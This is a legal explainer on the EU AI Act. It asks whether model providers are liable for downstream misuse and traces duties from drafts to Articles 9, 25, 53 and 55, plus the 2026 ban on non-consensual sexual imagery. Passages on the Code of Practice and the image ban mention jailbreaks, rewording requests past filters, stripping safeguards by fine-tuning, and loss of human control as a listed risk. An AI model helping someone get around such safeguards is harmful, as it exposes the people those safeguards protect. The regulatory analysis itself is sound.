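# Does the EU AI Act make model providers liable for all downstream misuse?

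## What does the claim say, and how did it arise?

The EU Artificial Intelligence Act, the European Union's general law on AI, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Its rules for developers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. In 2026 the EU amended parts of the Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Act mostly regulates AI according to how it is used. It prohibits a few uses, such as certain kinds of social scoring, sets conditions for a list of sensitive uses known as high-risk, such as recruitment, and places few or no requirements on the rest.

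Many people believe the Act makes the developer of a foundation model, a large model that others can build into their own products, liable for whatever those others do with it. On this view, if a fraudster uses a chatbot to write convincing letters to pensioners, or an employer uses one to weed out older applicants, the company that trained the model is liable.

The claim is that the Act creates liability, that this liability falls on the model's provider, and that it covers all misuse, including uses the provider forbade or could not have foreseen. Any one of these can be wrong on its own. For instance, a law might require a developer to test a model before release but leave compensation to other laws. Or it might require the developer to act only on misuse that someone had reported.

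### Models, systems and roles

A general-purpose AI model, the Act's term for a foundation model, can perform a wide range of tasks but is not a usable product by itself. Under recital 97, which the European Commission cites in its Q&A on the Act, a model becomes an AI system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. Often one firm makes the model and another makes the system.

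A laboratory that trains a language model and sells access to it is a model provider. A software company that connects the model to a store of CVs, adds a ranking function and sells the result under its own name as a recruitment tool is a downstream provider. A supermarket chain that uses the tool to shortlist cashiers is a deployer, but someone who uses a chatbot for private purposes is not. The law firm CMS notes in *General-purpose AI models* that the model provider and the system provider can be different companies and that duties may apply at both levels. A laboratory that sells its own chatbot holds both roles and owes both sets of duties.

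The think tank CERRE (2025) objects that the Act presumes a largely linear chain from model to system to deployer, while many firms now combine several models and services in a single product. The roles still exist in such a product, but an outsider may struggle to tell who holds each one.

### Regulatory duty and civil liability

A regulatory duty is an obligation that a public authority enforces, whether or not anyone has been harmed. Model providers must give downstream providers certain information about their models. If the laboratory withholds it, the recruitment-software company can complain through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The Commission can then investigate and, if it finds a breach, impose a fine, even if no job applicant was harmed. The company that complained receives none of the money.

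Civil liability starts from an injury. If faulty software in an infusion pump gives a patient too much of a drug, the patient can sue the manufacturer, and a court can order it to pay the patient compensation.

"Liable" can mean having to pay damages or being subject to regulatory duties, and even specialists use it for both. CMS's *AI Act*, a commentary of August 2023, advises providers of generative AI on how to avoid "being liable" when others put their systems to unplanned uses, in a passage about who must carry a provider's regulatory duties. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that researchers who publish their code and models alongside papers "may be held liable under the AI Act", meaning that the Act's obligations might apply to them. A reader who knows the word from accident claims could easily take either passage to be about damages.

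### The Council's draft of 2022

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 sorted AI by intended purpose and had no separate rules for technology without a single purpose. The Council (the governments of the member states) and the European Parliament, which both had to agree on the law, each tried to fill that gap.

The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) has a new title on "general purpose AI systems", a term that then also covered bare pre-trained models. Article 4a largely limited the obligations for these systems to those in Article 4b. Article 4b required any such system that someone might use as a high-risk system, or as a component of one, to meet the requirements for high-risk AI, including risk management, data governance and human oversight. These requirements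 would have applied only after the Commission adapted them to general-purpose technology, which it had to do within 18 months of the law's entry into force.

A provider's duties under the Act ordinarily depend on the system's intended purpose, which the provider itself states. For general-purpose systems, the Council replaced intended purpose with *possible* high-risk use in one paragraph of Article 4b. The provider's duties would therefore have depended on what customers might do with the system.

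Article 4c exempted a provider from Article 4b if it explicitly excluded all high-risk uses in its instructions or accompanying information. The exclusion had to be in good faith, and it did not count if the provider had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". A provider that detected misuse on the market, or learned of it from others, had to take "all necessary and proportionate measures" to prevent further misuse, taking into account its scale and seriousness. An earlier version referred to "statistically significant trends" of misuse, but the Council of the EU (2022) dropped the phrase as unclear.

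This draft probably came closest of all to the popular belief. It would have given model providers high-risk duties because of what others could do with their models, and required them to prevent further misuse once misuse had occurred. But Articles 4a to 4c did not oblige providers to compensate anyone for misuse that had already happened. Governments were also not pushing to make providers answer for misuse in general. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2022) reported that the same text excluded risks from "reasonably foreseeable misuse" from the risk management required of makers of high-risk systems. The final Act restored those risks.

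### Parliament's draft of 2023

Parliament voted on its own version on 14 June 2023, about six months after the release of ChatGPT. This version covered "foundation models" in a separate article, 28b (European Parliament, 2023). Before release, the provider of a foundation model would have had to identify and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document the risks it could not remove. It would also have had to control the quality of its training data, test the model with independent experts, write instructions for downstream providers, run a quality management system and register the model in an EU database. Providers of models for generative AI would have had to build in safeguards against output that breaks EU law and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data. These duties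 would have applied to open-source models too.

Much of this list concerns what others might do with a model, and the clause on unlawful output does so directly. But these are duties of design, testing and paperwork, and the word "liability" does not appear in Article 28b. Article 28 even conflicted with the popular belief. If another firm substantially modified an ordinary system so that it became high-risk, that firm became the provider. The original firm was no longer the provider of that specific system, but it owed the new provider documentation and technical help. Parliament extended the rule to foundation models integrated directly into a high-risk system.

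### Who voiced the fear

*EU AI Act To Target US Open Source Software* (2023), a blog post, spread widely in May 2023, days after the committee vote on Parliament's text and before the full Parliament had voted. Detlaf (2023), in a notice under the same title, credits the post to a writer called Delos Prime. According to the post, the Act would ban American companies from offering access to generative models through an API (a connection that lets one program use another). It also warned that open-source developers, and hosting services such as GitHub, "would be liable for making unlicensed models available", with fines of €20 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever was greater.

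Baldur Bjarnason's *The truth about the EU AI Act and foundation models* went through the draft clause by clause in reply. The draft's article on scope left the EU's existing rules on the liability of hosting services untouched, so GitHub could go on hosting model code. Bjarnason suspected that the alarm came from a misreading. One clause exempted open-source components from the Act and ended with a sentence denying that exemption to foundation models. Readers had apparently applied that sentence to all the clauses above it, including the one that protects hosts. On that reading, the clauses preserving consumer protection law and workers' rights would not have applied to foundation models either, which nobody could have intended. Bjarnason added that the draft treated "foundation model" and "high-risk" as separate categories, and that firms using a compliant model through an API would probably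 be fine.

Bjarnason is not a lawyer, but the text supports the argument. The post was right, though, that open-source foundation models were not exempt. Open Future's *Undermining the foundation of open source AI?* makes the same complaint more carefully, arguing that the obligations were "both too broad and too vague" and applied equally to models running at scale and to models merely placed in an open repository. But even taken at its word, the post was about penalties for *publishing* a model without approval, not liability for what users did with it afterwards. That distinction is easily lost in retelling. On a podcast, Detzel and Burke discussed the Act's "liability clauses", and Burke told listeners that those who write open-source software "can be held liable" even if they are based outside the EU.

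Industry also used the word "liability". Fortune (2023) reported that more than 150 executives, including the chief executives of Renault and Siemens and Meta's chief AI scientist, signed the *Open letter to the representatives of the European Commission* against Parliament's text on 30 June 2023. They wrote that companies "developing and implementing" generative AI would face "disproportionate compliance costs and disproportionate liability risks", but named no provision that would create those risks. The letter does not mention the AI Liability Directive, a separate proposal on compensation claims that was pending at the time. The signatories placed the risk on both developers and implementers, and accepted that a "duty of care in model development" should be enforceable. They objected to regulating foundation models regardless of use, but did not say that one party would be liable for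 every use.

### The opposite complaint

Others feared that model providers would be held responsible for too little. The worry goes back at least to an early Council draft, when the forum post *How do they define general purpose AI systems?* predicted that companies would escape conformity assessment (the check that a high-risk system meets the rules) for the systems that most needed it.

The issue became urgent in November 2023, when Germany, France and Italy proposed to leave foundation models to voluntary codes of conduct. In reply, *Protect the EU AI Act* (2023), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, argued that some defects arise in the model and cannot be fully repaired downstream. An application developer can reduce factual errors, but if the training data are biased, discriminatory output will increase whatever that developer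 does. If the burden were "dumped on downstream system providers", the institute argued, the firms that knew least about the model would have to manage its flaws, while its developers, who knew it best, would have little reason to fix them. The institute cited the European Digital SME Alliance, which had raised the same point on behalf of 45,000 enterprises. It accepted that downstream firms must deal with the risks of their own uses. Weeks before the final negotiations, smaller companies therefore had reason to fear that responsibility would fall on them rather than on model providers, the reverse of the popular belief.

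### What survived into the Act

The compromise took shape that same month. In a negotiating note of 28 November, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the presidency of the Council of the EU merged the two drafts. The merged text set what the presidency described as "only very limited obligations" for general-purpose models, and heavier ones for models posing systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. The note still contained part of Article 4b, for general-purpose systems that a deployer could use directly for at least one high-risk purpose.

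The final Act has no counterpart to Articles 4a to 4c. It does not subject general-purpose technology to the high-risk requirements merely because someone might put it to a high-risk use, and it does not require every model provider to act against misuse it detects. The Act kept parts of Article 28b. Article 53 requires model providers to supply documentation to downstream firms and summarise their training data, with lighter terms for open-source models. Only providers of models with systemic risk must now assess and reduce risks. They must also carry out adversarial testing, report serious incidents and protect their models against cyberattack (summary reposted by Backer, 2024). The rules for models no longer include registration of every model, the quality management system or the safeguards against unlawful output. *The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (Veale and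 Quintais, 2026) describes what remains as broadly a matter of transparency and intellectual property.

### The claim since 2025

No prominent politician, executive or lawyer appears to have made the claim in full. It circulates as a paraphrase, and well-known critics tend to object to something else. In 2025, 50 business leaders, including executives of Airbus and Mercedes-Benz, asked for a delay. According to Out-Law News, they objected to "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex EU regulations".

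A dispute from 2026 comes closer to the claim. In July, Dantas wrote about the first meeting of the AI Act Advisory Forum in *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*. Dantas is a member of the forum, which gives the Commission technical advice. Large model providers were arguing that the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems would cover almost every general-purpose model, because users can apply such a model to anything. Dantas thinks this misreads the draft. On Dantas's account, a general system counts as high-risk only if its provider presents it as able to do anything and does not genuinely limit or exclude the high-risk uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing invites those uses. This is close to the Council's exclusion rule of 2022. The dispute is about when a provider must meet the high-risk requirements,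 and nobody in Dantas's account suggests that the provider would have to compensate victims.

Some companies that buy AI hold a more practical version of this belief, treating the Act as a "provider problem" for OpenAI, Google or Anthropic to handle. Leung (2026), writing for compliance staff, warns that teams with this view mostly misunderstand how the Act's duties reach companies that build on those providers' models.

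## Who has which duties when a model is built into a product?

In the recruitment example, the laboratory's duties under the Act concern the model it provides, the software company's duties concern the CV-screening tool it builds and sells, and the supermarket chain's duties concern how it uses that tool.

### Firm A: the model

A has these duties only if its model counts as general-purpose. Under the European Commission's rough test, set out in guidelines of July 2025, a model counts if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps of computing) and it can generate language, images or video. Training a model with one billion parameters, which is small by current standards, takes about that much computing on a large dataset. The Commission allows for exceptions, both among models that meet the test and among those that don't.

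Article 53 requires A to keep technical documentation on how it trained, tested and evaluated the model, and to give it to the authorities on request. A must also write separate documentation for firms that want to build the model into their systems. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify works whose owners have reserved their rights and to respect those reservations. It must also publish a summary of the content it used for training, following a template from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

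A firm that builds a model into its product depends on documentation from the model's provider. Annex XII of the Act sets the minimum contents, including the tasks the model is meant to perform, the kinds of system it can go into, the acceptable use policies and how the model interacts with other software. According to the European Commission, the provider must also describe the type and origin of its training data and how it curated the data, and must supply all this without waiting for the firm to ask. The documentation is meant to enable the firm to understand what the model can and cannot do, and to meet its own duties under the Act. The provider may still protect its trade secrets.

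Article 53 does not require A to inspect B's product, monitor C or check how the model treats job applicants. Article 55 adds duties to assess and reduce risk, but only for models with systemic risk.

If A releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes its weights, architecture and usage information, A does not have to write either set of documentation. A still needs the copyright policy and the training summary. The licence must allow anyone to use, modify and redistribute the model, and the European Commission adds that A must not charge for the model. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

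### Firm B: the tool

B has the heaviest duties of the three. The European Commission lists CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of high-risk AI, and B becomes the provider of a high-risk system once it sells the tool under its own name.

B would struggle to argue that its tool falls outside that category. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) say that the tool stays in the category even if a human recruiter approves every decision, because human involvement does not change what the tool is for. B also cannot split the tool into a module that reads CVs and another that scores them, and have each judged separately, if together they influence the decision. The Act exempts systems that only do narrow procedural or preparatory work, but not if they profile people, and a tool that scores applicants on their CVs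 almost certainly does.

Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) lists risk management, data governance, transparency and human oversight among the requirements for a high-risk system. For a screening tool, data governance would include checking whether the data behind the ranking disadvantaged older applicants. Under Article 16, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, B must put the tool through a conformity assessment, draw up an EU declaration of conformity, attach the CE marking and comply with the registration rules before the tool goes on sale. Afterwards, B must keep the logs it controls and correct the tool if it does not comply.

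Article 16 has no exception for flaws that came from A's model. If A's training data made the model prefer younger applicants, B must still make the tool comply with the Act, even though B never saw the data.

### Employer C: the use

C must use the tool according to B's instructions. Article 26 also requires C to assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. A trainee who clicks "approve" on a list of 200 names would not meet that standard. If C controls the tool's input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the tool's purpose.

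C must monitor how the tool works in practice. If C has reason to think the tool may present a risk even when used as instructed, C must stop using it and inform B (or the distributor) and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces these rules. C must report a serious incident to B immediately, and then to the authority. It must keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

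C must tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. If C also used such a system on its existing staff, it would have to tell them and their representatives beforehand.

These duties belong to C, regardless of the terms in its contract with B about the tool's quality. In IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, a practitioner who helps deployers prepare for the Act reports repeatedly encountering the belief that compliance is "the vendor's job". This belief resembles the popular claim about model providers, but it shifts responsibility one step up the chain, to the vendor, instead of two, to the model provider.

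### How someone else becomes the provider

Under Article 25, the provider's role can move from one firm to another. A distributor, importer, deployer or other third party takes on all the duties of a high-risk system's provider if it rebrands or substantially modifies such a system, or if it changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

If C put its own name on B's tool and offered it to other shops, this rebranding would make C the provider. The two firms could divide the duties differently by contract, an option that Article 25 mentions only for rebranding.

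Article 3 defines a substantial modification as a change that B did not foresee or plan in its original conformity assessment, and that either affects the tool's compliance or alters the purpose for which B assessed it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the article as amended. C might make such a change by retraining the ranking function on its own past hiring decisions. If the tool is still high-risk afterwards, C becomes its provider.

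The change-of-purpose rule applies to systems that were not already high-risk. For instance, a consultancy might configure a general office assistant to rank job applicants and sell it for that purpose. Article 25 expressly includes general-purpose systems, so the assistant's versatility does not exempt the consultancy from a provider's duties.

In all three cases, the firm that first put the system on the market stops being the provider "of that specific AI system" but remains the provider of unchanged versions.

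The original provider must still help the new provider. Under the Digital Omnibus, where relevant to the new provider's compliance, it must supply enough technical documentation to assess whether the system complies, disclose the system's known limitations and the ways it fails, and give targeted technical access, including for testing and validation. Intellectual property and trade secrets remain protected.

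The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. In that case "this paragraph" does not apply, but the same paragraph also releases the original provider from the provider's role. On a literal reading, a provider that had ruled out high-risk use would avoid the duty to cooperate but also lose that release, so it would be penalized for being careful. The rest of the sentence mentions only cooperation and documentation, so the lawmakers probably meant to remove only those duties.

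These rules on changing roles, in Article 25(1) and (2), apply to AI *systems*, but A supplied a model. B created the screening tool, so A was never its provider and Article 25 could not release A from that role. A's duties under Article 53 continue as before. If A had instead sold B a finished chatbot, and B had turned it into the screening tool, the rules on changing roles would apply to both of them.

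Paragraph 4 does cover model suppliers. The provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies an AI model, system, tool, service or component for it must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. A and B therefore need such an agreement. The AI Office may publish free, voluntary template terms for these contracts.

Article 25(4) exempts suppliers of free and open-source components, but not suppliers of general-purpose models, even if their models are open-source. So if A publishes an open model without systemic risk, it does not have to write the Annex XII documentation, but on the wording of Article 25 it still needs a written agreement with every firm that builds a high-risk system on the model. Article 25 has no provision for how A should make that agreement with B if B downloaded the weights without A's knowledge.

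### An employer that screens CVs with a chatbot

Now suppose C stops using B's tool, and its recruiters instead paste CVs into a general chatbot that A sells. A's terms of service forbid using the chatbot for recruitment. A is now the provider of a system as well as a model, and the question is whether that system is high-risk.

The answer depends on the chatbot's intended purpose, which A sets through its instructions, advertising, sales material and technical documentation as well as its terms of service. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, which are in dispute at the AI Act Advisory Forum, treat a system that its provider markets for almost any use as high-risk unless the provider consistently limits or excludes high-risk uses in both its marketing and its terms. This applies especially where high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

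The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption against broadly marketed systems and warns that it "may set a high bar". The firm points out that many providers advertise their products for human resources and recruitment.

If A's brochures show the chatbot ranking applicants, A cannot rely on the ban in its terms. The chatbot was high-risk when A put it on the market, so A should have met all the requirements that B had to meet, and C is an ordinary deployer. A would be responsible because of how it sold the chatbot, not because C broke the terms.

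If A has clearly and consistently excluded recruitment, the chatbot is not high-risk as A supplies it. On the most natural reading of Article 25, C has then changed the chatbot's purpose and become the provider of a high-risk system. C would have to carry out the conformity assessment and attach the CE marking. Because A ruled out high-risk use, it would not have to give C any documentation, and few supermarket chains could meet these requirements on their own.

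That reading is somewhat uncertain. The Act defines intended purpose by what the provider's own materials say, and C has not changed A's materials, so C could argue that it misused the chatbot without modifying it. But a system is high-risk only if it is intended for a listed use. If C were right, neither A nor C would have any high-risk duties, even though C is using AI for a kind of decision the Act lists. The rule on changed purpose seems designed to prevent that. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 that will explain in more detail when each of the three routes applies.

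The Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk classification on 19 May 2026 and later extended the deadline for comments from 23 June to 23 July. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, the Commission has said it will adopt the final version by the end of 2026, but it does not seem to have appeared by early December. Even the final version will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but Jones Day expects the national authorities to use the guidelines as their benchmark.

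### When fine-tuning makes someone a model provider

B might also fine-tune A's model, training it further on CVs so that it ranks them better. B could then become the provider of a *model* as well as of the tool. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission says this happens only if the modification takes more than one third as much computation as training the original model did.

Suppose A's model has 70 billion parameters and A trained it on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per parameter per token, which gives 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. B would have to use more than a third of that, 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, to become a model provider. If B fine-tunes the whole model on half a million CVs of about 1,000 tokens each, it uses about 2.1 × 10^20 FLOP, one ten-thousandth of the threshold. To exceed the threshold, B would need to train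 on more than five trillion tokens, or about five billion CVs of that length.

Even above the threshold, B would need to document only what it changed and which new data it used. A would still have to document the original model. These guidelines are not binding either, though the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

The one-third test does not apply to the tool. B has all the duties of the provider of a high-risk system whether it fine-tunes the model heavily, lightly or not at all. If C retrains B's tool, the retraining can count as a substantial modification however little computation it takes.

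### What B can find out about the model

B is responsible for a product whose most important component it did not make. According to Recital 101, the documentation duty exists because downstream providers need a good understanding of the models they build on. In 2023, before the Act was final, the European Digital SME Alliance feared that smaller firms would be left to manage flaws they could not see. That warning doesn't show what firms now receive, but the final rules do leave B with gaps.

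If A's model is open-source and without systemic risk, A does not have to provide the Annex XII documentation. If the model is proprietary, B gets the documentation, but A can withhold trade secrets. The description of the model that Annex XII requires is also general, whereas B needs to know specifics, such as whether the model marks down CVs with a gap for childcare. B can try to obtain that information through the written agreement, but B may be a small software firm negotiating with one of the largest technology companies in the world.

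If A does not supply what Article 53 requires, B can use the complaints channel that the European Commission opened on 31 July 2026. B must show that it qualifies as a downstream provider, give reasons, and include enough information for the Commission to assess the alleged breach. It can write in any official EU language. The Commission treats complaints as confidential but does not accept anonymous ones, which may deter a firm whose product depends on the supplier. The channel covers only breaches of Articles 53 to 55, so B could not use it to complain that A refused to put useful terms into the written agreement under Article 25.

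### When the duties apply

The Commission has been able to enforce A's duties, including through fines, since 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

B and C have more time to comply. The high-risk rules for uses such as recruitment were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, which entered into force six days before that date, moved them to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as machinery, the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that they had missed two deadlines. Only one standard had appeared by October 2026.

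The postponement covers the rules on changing roles (Article 25) and the deployer's duties (Article 26), as well as the requirements for the tool itself. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), it applies to the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, and both articles are in the third. The *Article 26* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the same two dates for the deployer's duties.

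Until December 2027, only A has any of the duties described here. B can already demand the Annex XII documentation but cannot yet use Article 25 to insist on a written agreement.

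## When must a provider guard against misuse by others?

Three parts of the Act require some providers to guard against misuse by others. Article 55 covers large-scale risks from the most capable models and is the only one of the three that binds model providers as such. Article 9 covers foreseeable misuse of high-risk systems. A ban added to Article 5 in 2026 covers systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

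### Large-scale risks from the most capable models

Article 55 covers models with systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, the Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 FLOP, though this threshold is under review. It is a hundred times the rough threshold for counting as a general-purpose model. The model in the fine-tuning example falls below the systemic-risk threshold, because A would have had to train it on about 24 trillion tokens to reach it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities are equivalent to those of models above it. The provider of a model above the threshold can try to show that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk.

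The definition of systemic risk limits which misuse counts. The risk must be specific to the most capable models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale along the value chain. Using a chatbot to write scam letters to pensioners would rarely meet that definition, because much weaker models can also write convincing letters. The risk of a model guiding an amateur through making a pathogen would be a much clearer case.

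Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it do harmful things. The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from the model's development, release or use. Article 55 covers misuse by others mainly through this duty, because "use" is not limited to the provider's own customers. The provider must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and it must protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack. This protection also helps prevent misuse, since a thief who copies a model's weights can remove its safeguards.

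The article has little detail on how to do any of this. Most of the detail is in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document by independent experts that the Commission and the member states have accepted as an adequate way to show compliance. Its safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, names four risks that every signatory must examine:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
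- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers
- loss of human control over the model

The first three are largely about people misusing a model. For each risk, the signatory decides in advance how much it will accept, estimates how much the model poses, and goes ahead only if that amount is acceptable. Its safeguards might include filtering the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring what users ask for, or giving access in stages. These safeguards must withstand attempts to defeat them, such as jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals).

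The signatory must keep monitoring the model after release. It has two days to report the model's involvement in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and ten days to report its involvement in a death. It must also assign responsibility within the company for overseeing, owning, monitoring and independently checking these risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers this requirement.

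Suppose A's model does pose systemic risk and A does everything the chapter requires. A criminal then finds a new jailbreak and uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers. As Article 55 is worded, A has not breached the Act, because the article requires A to mitigate the risk, which means reducing it, and does not require A to prevent all misuse. But A must report the incident and, if it follows the Code, reassess the risk and repair the weakness. A would breach the Act if it ignored the jailbreak, or if it had never tested for an attack that other laboratories routinely test for.

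It is harder to say how much mitigation is enough. Article 55 sets no level, and the Code lets each signatory define its own, which the AI Office can question. The Commission may well judge A's choices after the hospital attack, when the missed jailbreak looks more obvious than it did before. Signing the Code does not fully protect A either. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) states in its recitals that codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity". Under Article 55, providers get that presumption by complying with a harmonised European standard. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission some other adequate means of compliance.

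### Foreseeable misuse of high-risk systems

From December 2027, Article 9 will apply to B, the maker of the CV-screening tool in the recruitment example, along with the other high-risk rules for recruitment. B will have to run a risk-management process for as long as the tool is in use, and the process must cover the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse. The Act defines such misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems.

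Suppose B sells its tool to rank job applicants, whom a recruiter will then review. B can predict that a busy recruiter will reject everyone ranked below fiftieth without opening their CVs, and that some employer will use the tool on existing staff to decide whom to dismiss. B could hardly predict that a criminal gang would use the rankings to choose targets for fake job offers.

Article 9 limits B's task to risks that it can reasonably reduce or remove through the tool's design, or by giving customers adequate technical information. Any remaining risk must be acceptable. B might therefore display the reasons for each score next to it, interrupt bulk rejections with a warning, and state in the instructions that it has not tested the tool for dismissals. Under recital 65, B does not have to train the tool further specifically to counter foreseeable misuse, though the lawmakers encourage it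 to consider doing so.

Article 9 requires B to evaluate the risks of foreseeable misuse, but the clause on adopting measures refers back only to the risks of using the tool as intended. On a literal reading, B could study bulk rejection and then do nothing about it. Other provisions make that reading unlikely, and a national authority would probably expect B to act. B's instructions must describe foreseeable misuse that may lead to risks, the tool's human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise those risks, and under recital 65, providers should mitigate them.

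B breaches Article 9 if it never considers bulk rejection, or if it leaves in place an unacceptable risk that it could have removed through design. If B has dealt with the risk properly and C's recruiters still reject applicants in bulk, against the instructions, C is in breach. If B was careless as well, both are in breach. Article 9 applies to A only if A itself provides a high-risk system, for instance by marketing its chatbot for ranking applicants.

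### Sexual images without consent

The ban added to Article 5 comes closer than anything else in the current Act to the popular belief that providers are liable for all downstream misuse. Since 2 December 2026, it has covered realistic images, video or audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. It also covers child sexual abuse material. The best-known targets are "nudification" apps, which undress people in photographs.

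A provider plainly breaches the ban if it places a system on the market for the purpose of making such material. But it can also breach the ban without intending anything of the kind, if two conditions are met:

- The material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the way the system works, and users can obtain it without significant technical modification.
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent that outcome, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and to correct misuse that the provider observes or others report.

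Suppose a small firm, D, builds a photo-editing app on an image model it downloaded and advertises the app for retouching holiday pictures. Users discover that an ordinary editing request will undress the person in a photograph nearly every time. If D has no filter against this, it is in breach, regardless of how it advertises the app. A result that nobody could repeat would not meet the test.

The European Parliament and Council list possible safeguards in a recital, including cleaning the training data, training the system to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, detecting abuse and giving people a way to report it. Under the recital, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. The article uses the stricter phrase "reliably prevent", and a recital cannot override an article. Still, the two together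 suggest that one image getting through does not prove a breach, although a filter that anyone can defeat by rewording the request probably does.

D must therefore plan for people getting around its safeguards without significantly modifying the system. If someone reports a new way to do this, D must take corrective measures that are reasonable for its app. The Council's 2022 draft included a similar duty to act on known misuse, but it covered general-purpose systems as a whole, while the 2026 ban limits the duty to these two kinds of material.

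Open-source systems are not exempt, but their providers may have fewer ways to correct misuse. The lawmakers expect authorities to take account of how a provider released its system. D can update a filter on its own servers overnight, while a developer who has published a complete system for download can publish a safer version but cannot change the copies people already have. The Regulation does not define "significant technical modification", so it is unclear whether the phrase covers a user who strips out the safeguards with a few hours of fine-tuning. If it does not, developers of open systems would have to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning, which is technically very difficult. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines about the ban until 8 January 2027.

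The ban applies to the provider of the *system*. One factor in the test is the system's training, but D did not train the model, so it must make up for the model's weaknesses with its own filters or choose another model. The laboratory that released the model is not the app's provider, so D's failure does not put the laboratory in breach of the ban. If the laboratory runs its own image generator, it is the provider of that system and the ban applies to it.

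A separate rule applies to deployers, who breach the ban only if they use a system *for the purpose* of making the prohibited material. This includes bypassing a lawful system's safeguards to make it. An advertising agency does not breach this rule by using D's poorly protected app to retouch pictures of shoes, or by producing a prohibited image by accident.

Private users are not deployers, so a teenager who uses D's system at home to turn a classmate's photograph into a fake nude does not seem to breach this ban, although the criminal law may well apply. D must still guard against such misuse, and a regulator could fine D for failing to hinder it even though the Act does not bind the teenager.

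Even so, the ban is narrow. Writing for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) welcomed the plan in *Addition to the AI Act* but asked lawmakers to keep legitimate uses out of it. The ban in the final text does not cover cartoonish images, images made with the person's explicit consent, or edits such as brightening an existing picture without exposing more of the body. Developers may also test whether their systems can produce child sexual abuse material, where national law gives them a defence for doing so. They may still build powerful image generators if they add the safeguards.

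### Fines and enforcement

The maximum fine depends on which duty the company has breached.

| Breach | Who enforces | Maximum fine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A model provider's duties, including Article 55 | Commission, through the AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover |
| A high-risk system provider's duties, including Article 9 | Usually a national authority | €15 million or 3% |
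| The ban on sexual images and abuse material | National authority or AI Office | €35 million or 7% |

For a large company, the higher of the two figures applies. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures for model providers, which Article 101 sets. Article 99 sets the fines for systems and caps them at the *lower* figure for small and medium-sized firms. If D has a turnover of €4 million, its maximum fine for breaching the ban is €280,000.

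The Commission can demand documents from model providers, evaluate their models, require them to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. It can fine a provider only for an intentional or negligent infringement. To fine A in the hospital example, the Commission would have to find a failure in A's own conduct, such as inadequate testing, and not just damage at the hospital.

Supervision of AI systems is split between the AI Office and national authorities. The Digital Omnibus put the AI Office in charge of systems built into very large online platforms and search engines, and of most systems whose underlying model was made by the same provider or another company in its group. The AI Office would therefore supervise a laboratory's own image generator, while a national authority would normally supervise D's app. The AI Office can inspect a provider's premises and make the provider's promises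 legally binding. If a provider defies its orders, it can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. The fines and penalties it collects go into the EU budget, not to victims.

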